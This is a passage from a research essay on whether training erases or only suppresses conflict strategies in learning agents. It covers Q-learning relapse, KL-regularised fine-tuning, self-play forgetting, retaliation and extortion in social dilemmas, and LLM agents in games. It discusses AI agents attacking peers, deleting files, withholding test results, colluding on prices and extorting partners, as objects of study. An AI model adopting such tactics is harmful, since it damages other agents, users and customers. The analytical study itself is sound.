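Each tenfold reduction in the probability of defection, p(D), takes almost ten times as long as the one before, because the update contains the shrinking factor p(D). Mei and colleagues prove that this slowness is general: even with exact gradients, the shortfall in expected reward after t updates shrinks only in proportion to 1/t. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) notes that softmax also keeps the probability of every action above zero after any finite number of updates. Defection therefore never disappears completely, and a tester could easily miss what is left. If the probability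 of defection is 0.1%, there is a 37% chance of seeing none in 1,000 decisions.

If the incentive reverses and defection earns 1 point more, the sign of dg/dt flips and the agent retraces its path. Going from 0.1% defection back to even odds takes 506 units of time, the same as the original fall from even odds to 0.1%. This simple model has no relearning savings, because g is the only record of the agent's past training. If a former defector and an agent that never favoured defection now defect equally often, they will learn to defect at the same speed.

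The comparison works only if testers match the two agents by their current behaviour. An agent that used to defect 99% of the time needs 54 units of peace training to bring that down to 50%, while a new agent given the same training ends up defecting 1% of the time. If testers matched the agents by length of training instead, the former defector would relearn to defect much faster, and they might mistake this for evidence of a hidden memory that the learning rule doesn't contain.

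The factor p(a) also makes a rarely chosen strategy slow to return. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) show this in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* with a game in which a player wins by matching the side of a coin its opponent shows. The opponent shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds, then tails. A policy-gradient player was slow to switch to tails because by then it almost never chose tails. Adding a third action that always loses made this much worse. The player's total shortfall against the best fixed choice then grew in proportion to the number of rounds, instead of roughly in proportion to its square root.

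Hennes and colleagues address this by dropping the factor p(a) from the update. In the example above, g would then equal t, so defection would fall to 1% at t = 4.6 and to 0.1% at t = 6.9, and would come back just as fast. A long period of cooperation would still delay the return, since g keeps growing for as long as cooperation has the higher payoff. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) reports a similar effect in rock-paper-scissors with payoffs that change every 3,000 iterations, where rules of this type slowed down considerably after each change.

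These calculations average over both actions at every update, whereas a real agent learns only from the actions it takes. An agent that defects 0.1% of the time needs 1,000 decisions on average to discover that defecting is now rewarded.

### Q-learning: the value of an attack goes stale

A Q-learning agent, like those in Gathering, usually takes the action with the highest estimated value. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) describes the basic version, in which each update changes only the value of the action the agent has just taken.

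Take an agent that has learned that attacking a rival is worth 2 points. It has a learning rate of 0.1, ignores future rewards and never explores. Cooperation then starts to earn 3 points, so the agent stops attacking. However long the peace lasts, the stored value of attacking stays at 2. Later, the reward for cooperation drops to 1. After n more steps, the value of cooperation is

1 + 2 × 0.9ⁿ,

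which falls below 2 at the seventh step. The agent attacks at its next decision, and if attacks still earn 2 points, it attacks every time from then on.

The agent resumed attacking without having to relearn anything about it. A control agent that had never fought, with its value for attacking still at its initial 0, would keep cooperating. So the attack had only been suppressed, and further training on cooperation alone reactivated it. This is also a simple mechanism for resurgence like that seen in animals.

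The relapse is shorter if the rival has learned to defend itself, so that the attacker now loses 1 point per attack. The first failed attack lowers the stored value of attacking from 2 to 1.7, and the agent cooperates until the stored value of cooperation has also fallen below 1.7, then attacks again. After the fourth attack, the stored value of attacking is 0.97, less than cooperation earns, and the agent stops attacking permanently. Four attacks may do little harm in an apple orchard, but a single attack does serious harm if it deletes another agent's files.

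Exploration during the peace would have prevented this relapse. If the agent acted at random 5% of the time, and half of those actions were attacks, it would try an attack about once every 40 steps. Four failed attacks, which would take about 160 steps, would correct the attack's stored value. A Q-learning agent therefore unlearns an attack by trying it and failing. Blocking attacks during training leaves their stored value unchanged, so it would be safer to let them fail in a simulation.

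The correction is slow when agents rarely explore. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that while two agents that started out defecting keep defecting, the values of their other choices can change by at most an amount proportional to the number of exploratory moves.

Stale value estimates can also sustain cooperation. Banchio and Mantegazza studied Q-learners that play the Prisoner's Dilemma without any memory of past rounds. While both cooperate, each learns that cooperation earns a high reward. One then discovers through exploration that defection earns even more, and soon both defect, which lowers their estimates of defection's value. Because they now rarely cooperate, their estimates of cooperation's value stay close to their earlier level. Once the estimates for defection fall below those for cooperation, the agents return to cooperating.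 They repeat this cycle and cooperate most of the time.

Agents that update all their values at the same speed don't fall into this cycle, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they learn to defect. Cooperation also vanishes once exploration exceeds a threshold that depends on the payoffs, according to *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023). So the correction that would remove a dormant attack from the first agent would also end cooperation between these two.

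### Fine-tuning: the reference model keeps a share

Developers who fine-tune a language model with rewards usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, the version they started from. The training then maximises

expected reward − β × KL(p, p_ref),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p(a) / p_ref(a)) over the actions that the new model takes, and it is zero if the two models behave identically. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy by setting the derivative to zero. This gives log p(a) = log p_ref(a) + r(a)/β + a constant, so

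p(a) is proportional to p_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β).

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) shows that this optimum is unique and notes that physicists and control theorists knew the formula long before researchers who fine-tune language models rediscovered it.

If the reference model attacks in 20% of disputes, peaceful conduct earns 1 point more, and the penalty strength β is 0.1, the odds of an attack start at 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and training multiplies them by exp(−1/0.1) = exp(−10). The trained model then attacks in about 11 disputes per million. With a stronger penalty, β = 0.5, it would still attack in 3.3% of disputes. The exponential is never zero, so any action the reference model could take remains possible at the optimum. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives a formal proof.

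The larger risk comes from situations in which training never created a reward gap. There the exponentials cancel, p equals p_ref, and the old attack rate of 20% can remain. A coding agent trained on disputes over memory might almost never attack in those, yet still attack in one out of five disputes over test results. Training may often miss such situations, since *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) finds that suppression training puts almost no weight on the partly misaligned situations that arise when a behaviour returns.

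The choice of reference model also affects whether attacks return after the developers stop rewarding peace. If they continue training with the original reference, the optimum goes back to 20% attacks, although nobody rewards attacking. If they make the peaceful model the new reference, the optimum stays at 11 per million. A later reward gap of 1 point in favour of attacking would raise attacks to 20% with the new reference and to 99.98% with the original.

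The formula gives the optimum, but a real model may keep fewer attacks than that, or more if training stops early. In the example, giving up the last 11 attacks per million would lower the score by only about a millionth of a point, so the penalty does almost nothing to preserve them. *ARMOR* (2026) explains that the usual penalty applies when the new model produces something the reference model rarely would, but not when it drops something the reference model used to do. A weak penalty can even make the model drop more behaviours. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if the network cannot represent the ideal mixture of behaviours, training with a small β tends to concentrate the model on a few outputs.

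### Shared weights

In these examples, learning in one situation has no effect on any other. In a neural network the same weights serve many situations, so an update in one place changes behaviour elsewhere. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, give a formula for this. When training reinforces response j with strength A, the log-probability of another response i changes by approximately

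η A (Uᵢ · Uⱼ),

where U is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that response more likely. If two responses need similar changes to the weights, the product is positive and they become more or less likely together. If it is near zero, training on one leaves the other alone.

Shared weights could therefore carry restraint to new situations. If attacks over memory and attacks over test results need similar changes to the weights, training against the first also reduces the second, and the 20% in the last example would fall. But the agent's ability to terminate its own hung jobs may depend on the same weights, so training could damage that too. Huang and colleagues found that solutions to maths problems were coupled much more strongly when they used the same method. If attacks behave in the same way, restraint would carry over well to new victims but less well to new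 methods of attack.

Huang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning can make a model lose strategies. When they trained models on problems with automatically checked answers, the models increasingly relied on a single approach to each problem, and in many runs their accuracy later collapsed. A penalty with a fixed weight (β) didn't reliably prevent this. Prompts also became progressively less effective at bringing out the other approaches. Their training method, which keeps several approaches in use, raised the share of problems solved from a mathematics competition by up to 32.6 percentage points when each model had 128 attempts.

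That gap suggests that ordinary training did more than make the other approaches less common, because an approach that a model uses in 2% of attempts has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in 128. However, Huang and colleagues' method may also have taught the model new approaches, so the gap doesn't measure only what ordinary training lost. A better test would measure a collapsed model's relearning savings on a lost approach.

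### Forgetting in self-play

When a neural network learns something new, it can sharply lose earlier abilities. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it is a familiar problem in self-play, where an agent trains against copies of itself. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the typical failure, in which the agent adapts too closely to its current opponent and forgets how to beat earlier versions. In *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020), agents learned a version of rock-paper-scissors. Those that trained only against their latest selves kept cycling through the same strategies, forgetting and relearning them, while those that trained against versions from their whole history seemed less affected.

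This is some of the best evidence that training can erase a strategy. An agent in self-play is rewarded for winning throughout, so a change of incentives can't explain why it loses to an old opponent. It has lost some of the skill, at least for the moment. In basic Q-learning, a table preserves an unused strategy perfectly, but in a network later updates can overwrite it. The cycles also show, however, that agents rediscover forgotten strategies once those strategies earn reward again.

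Developers keep old opponents in training to prevent forgetting. OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2, played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against past ones. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that the games against past versions were meant to avoid "strategy collapse", in which an agent keeps only the narrow set of strategies that beats its immediate predecessor. AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 StarCraft II program, is the best-known example of this approach and trained in a league of past and specialised opponents.

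Leagues often choose opponents by how well the agent does against them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) gives two common weightings. If x is the agent's chance of winning, (1 − x)ᵖ favours the hardest opponents and x(1 − x) favours evenly matched ones. Both give zero weight to an opponent the agent always beats. If the agent forgets how to beat that opponent, x falls and the opponent returns to training.

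Developers still train agents in leagues. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents raced against about 55 saved versions of themselves 75% of the time, and otherwise against a fixed pool that included aggressive, high-risk racers. Leagues are designed to stop racing and StarCraft agents from forgetting skills that their developers want to keep, but a developer who wanted to remove a conflict strategy would need the agent to forget it.

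One recent experiment shows some attacks weakening during training. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) trained adversaries to mislead wind farm controllers with false sensor readings. In two of three training schemes, the adversaries ended up confusing an expert controller less than they had in the first round. The third scheme, self-play, produced the strongest attackers. The weakening was unintended, since all the adversaries were still training to attack. Some controllers similarly forgot how to run the farm with clean sensors. This kind of forgetting isn't selective, so it is a poor way to remove attacks. It is also unclear whether the weakened adversaries would have relearned strong attacks faster than new adversaries would have learned them.

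### Does reinforcement learning change a model less than supervised fine-tuning?

If further training can overwrite a strategy, it matters how far the training moves the model. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce examples that usually come from people or other models. Reinforcement learning is typically on-policy, meaning the model learns from outputs it has just produced. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared the two methods on mathematics, science questions, tool use and a robotics task. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning the new task and retaining older abilities. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task while hardly changing performance on unrelated older tasks, whereas similar improvements from supervised fine-tuning came with substantial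 forgetting.

Their explanation is that many different policies can solve a new task, and on-policy learning tends to find one close to the original. They measured this distance as the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in language models. Supervised training forgot even less than reinforcement learning when its examples came from the solution closest to the original model, so the distance seems to matter more than the method. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning moved models less and caused less forgetting, but the correlation between how far a model moved and how much it forgot was only moderate, at 0.52.

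There are theoretical reasons to expect reinforcement learning to cause less forgetting than supervised training. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows that, in a simple linear model, supervised training can cause forgetting even when every example is correct, because the model also learns the style of the examples, which disturbs its older decisions. An idealised form of reinforcement learning avoids this because it rewards any correct answer, whatever its style. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that several models lost almost none of their ability to follow instructions after reinforcement learning.

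Other studies compare how reinforcement learning and supervised training change a model's weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised training. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026), the average size of the change was about 0.03 for reinforcement learning and 7.4 for supervised training. The two methods may also change different weights. According to *The Path Not Taken* (2025), reinforcement learning tends to avoid the weights with the most influence on the network, while supervised training targets them.

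A large share of unchanged weights is weak evidence that an old strategy has survived. Shenfeld and colleagues traced the unchanged weights to a number format with limited precision, in which very small updates round to zero. When they repeated the training in a more precise format, the models performed identically, but the updates were no longer concentrated in a few weights. Measures of weight change also predicted forgetting much less accurately than the KL divergence did.

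Two later studies question whether a model keeps its older abilities because it learns from its own outputs. One of them, *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026), trained small models to imitate larger ones, using text from either the small model or the large one and keeping everything else the same. Performance on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 percentage points at a low learning rate, but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at a rate five times higher. The source of the text made little difference by comparison. This training used no reward, so the result applies only indirectly to reinforcement learning.

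*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) reached a similar conclusion for supervised fine-tuning. In a tool-use task, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered performance on the new task by about 1 percentage point but preserved 9.3 points more on older ones. The paper also repeated one comparison from *Retaining by Doing* in which supervised training had caused severe forgetting. With better settings, supervised training matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no loss elsewhere. Most of the paper's other comparisons were with an on-policy form of imitation, which still did better on one of three tasks, a set of bar exam questions. So the results show that supervised training needn't cause much forgetting, but they don't refute the finding of *RL's Razor*, which had also varied the settings.

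All these studies measured the loss of useful skills, and none measured conflict between agents. If their results also apply to conflict, a method that preserves old skills will probably preserve old attacks too, at least in situations the new training doesn't cover. Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to teach coding agents to share memory. The smallest change that earns the reward is to stop attacking in disputes over memory, which leaves the agents' behavior in other disputes mostly unchanged. Gentle supervised training would have the same weakness.

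More forceful training might overwrite more of the old attacks, but it could also destroy restraint that the model learned earlier. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, most of the loss occurred in tasks where the model writes its own answers, including refusing harmful requests and resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) likewise found that safety scores fell further when later fine-tuning changed a model more, though larger models lost less.

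## Does stable cooperation need a conflict strategy held in reserve?

Training that completely erased an agent's hostile behaviour could leave it open to exploitation. Agents that pursue their own rewards often cooperate because cheating would provoke retaliation, which isn't seen as long as nobody cheats. A developer who removed the agents' tendency to retaliate would notice no difference until they met an agent willing to exploit them.

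### Punishment that never happens

Defecting is always the better choice in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not necessarily when the same two agents play repeatedly. Game theorists call cooperation based on repeated encounters direct reciprocity, and *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* (2012) notes that it depends on both repetition and the possibility of retaliation.

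The harshest form of retaliation is permanent. An agent playing "grim trigger" cooperates until its partner defects, then defects forever. Take the payoffs used earlier: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 4 for exploiting a cooperator and 0 for being exploited. A partner that always cooperates with this agent earns

3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3 / (1 − γ),

where the discount factor γ can also stand for the chance that there will be another round. A partner that defects from the start earns 4 once and 1 from then on:

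4 + γ + γ² + … = 4 + γ / (1 − γ).

Multiplying both by 1 − γ shows that cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 4 − 3γ, or γ ≥ 1/3. If γ is the chance of another round, this condition holds when games last at least one and a half rounds on average.

An agent can also deter cheating with a much milder response, defecting for only one round after its partner cheats and then cooperating again. The partner gains 1 point now and loses 2 in the next round, so cheating brings no net gain if γ is at least 1/2. With γ = 0.9, the partner's discounted loss is 18 points under permanent retaliation and 1.8 under a single round, and either is more than the 1 point it gained. A coding agent could therefore deter its partner from taking too much memory by withholding test results once, without deleting any files.

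Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, point out that cooperation can depend on threats that are never carried out. When its partners all cooperate, a grim-trigger agent behaves exactly like one that always cooperates. But defection is only suppressed in the grim-trigger agent, as it was in the tit-for-tat agents that chose their partners, and one hostile move is enough to make it defect.

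An agent that trains further among cooperators gets no reward or penalty for a response it never uses. In a neural network, updates for other tasks could weaken that response without anyone noticing, just as they can weaken an unused attack.

### Populations that lose the threat

Evolutionary game theory studies what happens when successful strategies spread through a population. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) uses the payoffs above in a model with three strategies: always cooperate, always defect, and a tit-for-tat that starts by cooperating. With a 0.9 chance of another round and no defectors in the population, everyone earns 3 points per round, whether or not they would retaliate against a defector.

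A newcomer that always defects earns 4 points per round from unconditional cooperators. From a tit-for-tat player it earns 4 in the first round and 1 in each later round, a weighted average of 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3. If a share x of the population cooperates unconditionally, the newcomer earns

4x + 1.3(1 − x) = 1.3 + 2.7x.

A defector's payoff exceeds 3 once x, the share of unconditional cooperators, is above 1.7/2.7, or about 63%. Up to that point, the tit-for-tat players protect the unconditional cooperators. Longer games raise the limit only slightly, because the share of tit-for-tat players must be at least 1/(3γ), which is never less than a third.

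However, nothing keeps the population below the limit. Tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators earn the same while everyone cooperates, so their shares change by chance (neutral drift). In García and Traulsen's simulations of 20 players, the population spent a significant amount of time cooperating as a mixture of the two. Defectors could easily invade once drift had produced enough unconditional cooperators.

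Van Veelen, an economist, introduced the term "indirect invasion" for this sequence. Defectors do badly against tit-for-tat, so they can't invade a population of tit-for-tat players directly, but unconditional cooperators can drift in and make an invasion profitable. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, explain that every equilibrium of the repeated game is open to some such invasion if the game is long enough and nothing limits which strategies can appear. They therefore expect populations to move back and forth between cooperation and defection, and argue that more sophisticated players won't prevent this. Fewer retaliators are needed to restore cooperation than to protect it. With the payoffs above, tit-for-tat players do better than defectors once they make up about 6% of a large population in which everyone else defects.

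García and Traulsen also warn against testing too few strategies. When they included every strategy that reacts to the partner's last move, the population cooperated somewhat less. One added strategy cooperates once and then always defects, so a tester who watched only the first move would take it for a cooperator. This strategy could become about as common as plain defection.

In another model they describe, playing tit-for-tat slightly reduces an agent's payoff, so unconditional cooperators have an advantage and take over without the help of chance. Training against hostility could have the same effect on AI agents if it penalises retaliation along with unprovoked attacks. If one developer supplied 70% of the agents in a market and trained all of them to cooperate unconditionally, a defecting newcomer would earn 3.19 points per round while the residents earned 3, even if all the other agents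 played tit-for-tat.

In these models, whole strategies are copied according to their success, which is closer to customers choosing among products than to gradient training inside one network. The models show when defection would be advantageous. Agents with frozen weights would keep cooperating even then, so the threat would come from new agents, or from existing agents that were still learning and rediscovered defection.

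### Agents with two policies

Lerer and Peysakhovich built an agent that keeps a defecting policy in reserve. They trained this policy by self-play on the agent's own rewards, and a cooperative policy by self-play on the sum of both agents' rewards. The agent starts with the cooperative policy. Whenever its partner departs from that policy, the agent estimates the partner's gain by simulating how the game would continue with and without the departure, and adds it to a running total. If the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the defecting policy just long enough for the partner to lose more than it gained. It then returns to cooperation, whatever the partner did in the meantime.

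One test was Coins, a two-agent game similar to the coin-collecting game Altmann and colleagues used. An agent earns 1 point for each coin it takes and, as in their game, its partner loses 2 points if the coin is the partner's colour. The table gives average scores over 1,000 games for each pairing. The third column compares the agent's score against a defector with the score another defector would have got in its place. The last column shows how much a partner gains by cooperating with the agent rather than defecting.

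| Agent | Score with a copy of itself | Score against a defector, relative to defecting | Partner's gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defects | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Switches between policies | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Deleting the switching agent's defecting policy would leave the agent that always cooperates. When paired with a copy of itself, this agent does slightly better than the switching agent, by 5 points. But a defector can exploit it much more heavily, and its partner gains 41 points by cheating, whereas cheating the switching agent would lose the partner 33. A modified version of the video game Pong gave the same pattern with smaller numbers.

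Lerer and Peysakhovich also paired each kind of agent, with its policy fixed, with a selfish agent that was still learning. In Coins, the learners exploited the pure cooperator but learned to cooperate with the switching agent. Removing an agent's threat could therefore affect how other agents train as well as the outcome of a single game. The researchers tried to repeat the experiment in Pong but found their learning method unstable there.

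In Coins the reserve policy only takes the wrong coins. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, used a similar design in Gathering, where defecting means shooting at the rival. They too trained a cooperative and a defecting policy, but their agent blends the two:

policy = w × cooperative policy + (1 − w) × defecting policy.

A separate network uses the last 50 game states to estimate how cooperative the partner is, and the agent sets w slightly above that estimate. Two of these agents reached full cooperation from every starting point, even when both began with the defecting policy. They took longer in Gathering than in a simpler fruit-collecting game, because neither would cooperate until both had stopped firing. Against partners that switched between cooperating and defecting, the agent earned more than a pure cooperator would have,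 and the pair's total reward was higher than if the agent had always defected.

Fixing w at 1 would stop the shooting but also remove the agent's protection. Neither team tested whether a milder reserve policy, such as picking apples closer to the rival without firing, would have worked as well.

### Agents that learn to retaliate

Some agents learn to retaliate without a designer building it in. In the best-known example, from economics, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports simulations in which firms set prices by Q-learning and learned to charge more than they would under competition. When the researchers forced one firm to cut its price, its rival cut its own price in response, and prices then gradually returned to their earlier level. Observing only the high prices would not have revealed this response. Removing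 it might be desirable here, because the firms' cooperation comes at their customers' expense.

Steady cooperation doesn't prove that a threat of retaliation sustains it. Banchio and Mantegazza's Q-learners mostly cooperated even though they had no memory of past rounds and so couldn't retaliate. A good way to test for such a threat is to force one agent to defect and see whether the other retaliates.

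Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, ran such a test with agents based on Google's Gemini Pro. In their game, a Cournot competition, two agents choose how much to produce, and each earns its quantity times (15 − total quantity). If each produces 3.75, both earn 28.1, the best they can do jointly. If each plays its best response to the other, both produce 5 and earn 25. But an agent that produces 5.625 while its partner stays at 3.75 earns 31.6 and leaves the partner with 21.1.

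The agents began at a quantity of 5 and reached 3.75 by round 5. In round 6 the researchers forced one of them up to 5.625, and the other responded with 5. In round 7 they cut the first agent to 2.5, and the other returned to 3.75.

Yao and colleagues interpret this as punishment followed by forgiveness. The payoffs give this some support. The most profitable reply to 5.625 would have been about 4.7, and by producing 5 instead, the agent earned 0.1 points less and left its partner with 1.8 points less. However, both agents had started at 5, so the agent may just have gone back to ordinary competition.

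The example is a single run, and the prompt's wording could matter a great deal. The cooperative prompt that Yao and colleagues print for their other game tells the agent to punish a partner that exploits it. If the agents in the betrayal test had similar instructions, their retaliation is more a sign that they followed the prompt than that the model already had a retaliatory strategy.

They also found that an agent raised its quantity to 4.5 in round 9 and played the most profitable reply in the final round. The theory predicts this when both sides know when the game will end, since nobody can retaliate after the last round. The weights didn't change, so the agent started to exploit its partner after several rounds of cooperation only because the end was near.

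A player can also pressure a partner through extortion, which makes cooperation the partner's best reply while the extorter keeps the larger share. García and van Veelen mention extortion strategies that guarantee a player twice its opponent's payoff. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), agents learn to extort each other and end up cooperating.

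Weis and colleagues trained agents on 100-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for exploiting and −1 for being exploited. Each agent played half its games with another learner and half with simple partners that reacted to the previous round in ways the researchers had drawn at random. During each game, the agents had to work out which kind of partner they had. Across 10 runs, these agents learned to cooperate with each other. They learned to defect against each other when the researchers left out the random partners or revealed each partner's identity at the start.

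The researchers then reproduced the process in stages:

- They trained an agent against random partners only. It learned to identify each partner's strategy within a game and adapt to it.
- They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by playing so that the frozen agent adapted towards cooperation on unfair terms.
- They trained two extorters against each other. Each one's pressure made the other more cooperative within a game, and training then reinforced the cooperation.

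The last stage was less reliable with a more standard learning method. The two extorters first moved towards cooperation, but some runs later collapsed into mutual defection.

A tester who saw only the final cooperation would miss the extortion that produced it. Weis and colleagues didn't test whether the extortion survives in the finished agents. The agents probably keep some readiness to exploit, because half of their training games still reward them for finding the best reply to a random partner, and defecting is the best reply to one that rarely retaliates. Partway through training, the agents defected heavily once they identified a partner that didn't respond in kind.

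### Aggressive and cooperative strategies in competition

Retaliation could also help cooperative agents survive competition with aggressive ones. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both since superseded, to write complete strategies for a 1,000-round Prisoner's Dilemma. For each model and style of prompt, they collected 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies and turned them into computer programs. The payoffs were the same as above, except that exploiting a cooperator earned 5.

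Most of the cooperative strategies cooperated first and then played something close to tit-for-tat, defecting against opponents that defected. With ChatGPT-4o's basic prompt, they cooperated in nearly every round with each other but in only 37% of rounds against aggressive strategies.

Willis and colleagues then ran contests among 12 players, each with one of the three attitudes. For each match, a player drew a strategy at random from those written for its attitude. After every tournament, a copy of one player replaced another, with higher scorers more likely to be copied, until only one attitude was left. The table shows how many of the 100 contests in each setting ended with only aggressive players. In the contests with noise, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed.

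| Strategies | Equal start | Equal start, noise | 8 of 12 aggressive | 8 of 12 aggressive, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, basic prompt | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| ChatGPT-4o, after self-criticism | 19% | 28% | 49% | 63% |
| ChatGPT-4o, prompt in story form | 13% | 23% | 35% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, basic prompt | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, after self-criticism | 16% | 37% | 50% | 60% |
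| If attitude made no difference | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

Without noise, aggressive players were at a disadvantage when the population started with equal numbers of each type. They did best with ChatGPT-4o's basic prompt and an aggressive majority, because an aggressive player there earned 1.81 points per round against another aggressive player, while a cooperative player earned only 1.55 against an aggressive one. Self-criticism improved the payoffs of ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies, mostly by making them cooperate more.

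These contests provide little evidence on whether defectors return after cooperators have won. The rules allowed no mutation, so an attitude that died out could not come back, and every contest stopped as soon as one attitude remained. Willis and colleagues also didn't include strategies that cooperate unconditionally as a separate group, so the contests don't show how much of the cooperative players' success came from retaliation.

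### Escalation by mistake

Noise raised the aggressive share in nine of the ten comparisons in the table, though some of the differences are small. Willis and colleagues suggest that accidental defections make deliberate ones harder to recognise, so a mildly aggressive player can defect more without being punished. Noise also hurts cooperators when they play each other. With the basic prompt, two cooperative strategies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned nearly 3 points per round without noise and about 2.1 with it.

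Grim trigger's results in Coins are an extreme case. Two grim-trigger agents should cooperate perfectly, but they scored 2 points, compared with 68 for pure cooperators. Two separately trained networks don't make identical moves even when both are cooperating, and grim trigger treats any difference as a betrayal. Even if each agent misread only one move in 1,000, a pair would have a 37% chance of getting through 500 moves without a permanent breakdown.

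The switching agent avoids most of this because it judges a move by how much the partner gains from it and ignores harmless differences. A higher threshold makes it more tolerant of errors but lets the partner cheat more before it responds. Longer punishment deters cheating more strongly but makes each false alarm more damaging.

Betrayal is even harder to detect when an agent can't see what its partner does. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, built a switching agent that looks only at its own rewards. In their fishing game, two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other's catch. A young fish is worth 1 point, but 3 if it swims across and matures, so cooperating means leaving the young fish for the partner. When the agent's total catch falls below what it should have earned with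 a cooperative partner, it starts taking young fish too. This kept defectors from fully exploiting it and maintained cooperation with cooperators.

The same method failed in short games when the harm was rare but severe. In one version of Pong, scoring usually took no points from the partner but occasionally took many, with the same average loss as before. Defectors could exploit the agent because it often took too long to notice them. A coding agent that retaliated only after losing files would have the same weakness, since most of the damage would already be done.

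Mistakes also give unconditional cooperators an advantage over tit-for-tat. In a very long game with rare mistakes, two tit-for-tat players spend equal time in all four outcomes and average 2 points per round, while an unconditional cooperator paired with tit-for-tat averages close to 3. Players who make mistakes therefore have a reason to give up retaliation, but if too many do, defectors can invade.

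### What could replace retaliation

Outside enforcement is the most direct substitute. The 2-point fine from the earlier example deters defection if the enforcer catches more than half of all defections, since the expected fine then exceeds the 1 point gained by defecting. Agents then don't need to retaliate, and developers can inspect one enforcement system instead of every agent's reactions. But agents without any response of their own would have no protection if the enforcement failed or didn't cover some kind of harm.

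Partner choice is another possibility. The partner-selection experiment described earlier produced cooperation, but its agents had also learned tit-for-tat, so partner choice worked alongside retaliation. If agents could only walk away, the result would depend on how quickly a defector found a new partner. A defector that always meets a new cooperator immediately earns 4 each round, so leaving doesn't deter it. If it has to wait one round between partners without earning anything, it averages 2, which is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating.

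*Repeated games with partner choice* (2025) notes that when some players leave their partners, the mix of players looking for a partner can differ from the mix in the whole population. Defectors would tend to collect in that pool because their partners keep leaving them. This makes defecting less rewarding, but it also makes finding a new partner riskier for a cooperator that has just left a defector.

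Developers could also give agents shared goals. If each agent values its partner's points at a fraction w of its own, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 + 3w and exploiting it is worth 4. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 4w and defecting is worth 1 + w. Either way, cooperation is better once w exceeds 1/3, even in a single round, where retaliation is impossible. Moral fine-tuning of language models also targets what the agent values rather than what its partner might do.

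Shared goals protect only agents whose partners have them too. Lerer and Peysakhovich's pure cooperator, which had learned from the sum of both agents' rewards, lost 58 points to defectors. It may be safer to have agents that care about each other's rewards but can still refuse to deal with a partner that cheats. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that in trade, the reserve policy can simply be to stop doing business with the other agent. An agent that does this would fail a test that counts every refusal to cooperate as hostility, so testers would need to check whether it goes further than refusing and whether it cooperates again once its partner does.

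## Can a language-model agent be trained out of a selfish strategy?

A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about cooperation and betrayal before it plays its first game, and its developers have usually trained it to be helpful. It therefore starts with tendencies that a new agent in Gathering doesn't have. Several research teams have tried to change these tendencies by fine-tuning models on simple games, some towards cooperation and some towards self-interest.

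### From selfish to moral rewards

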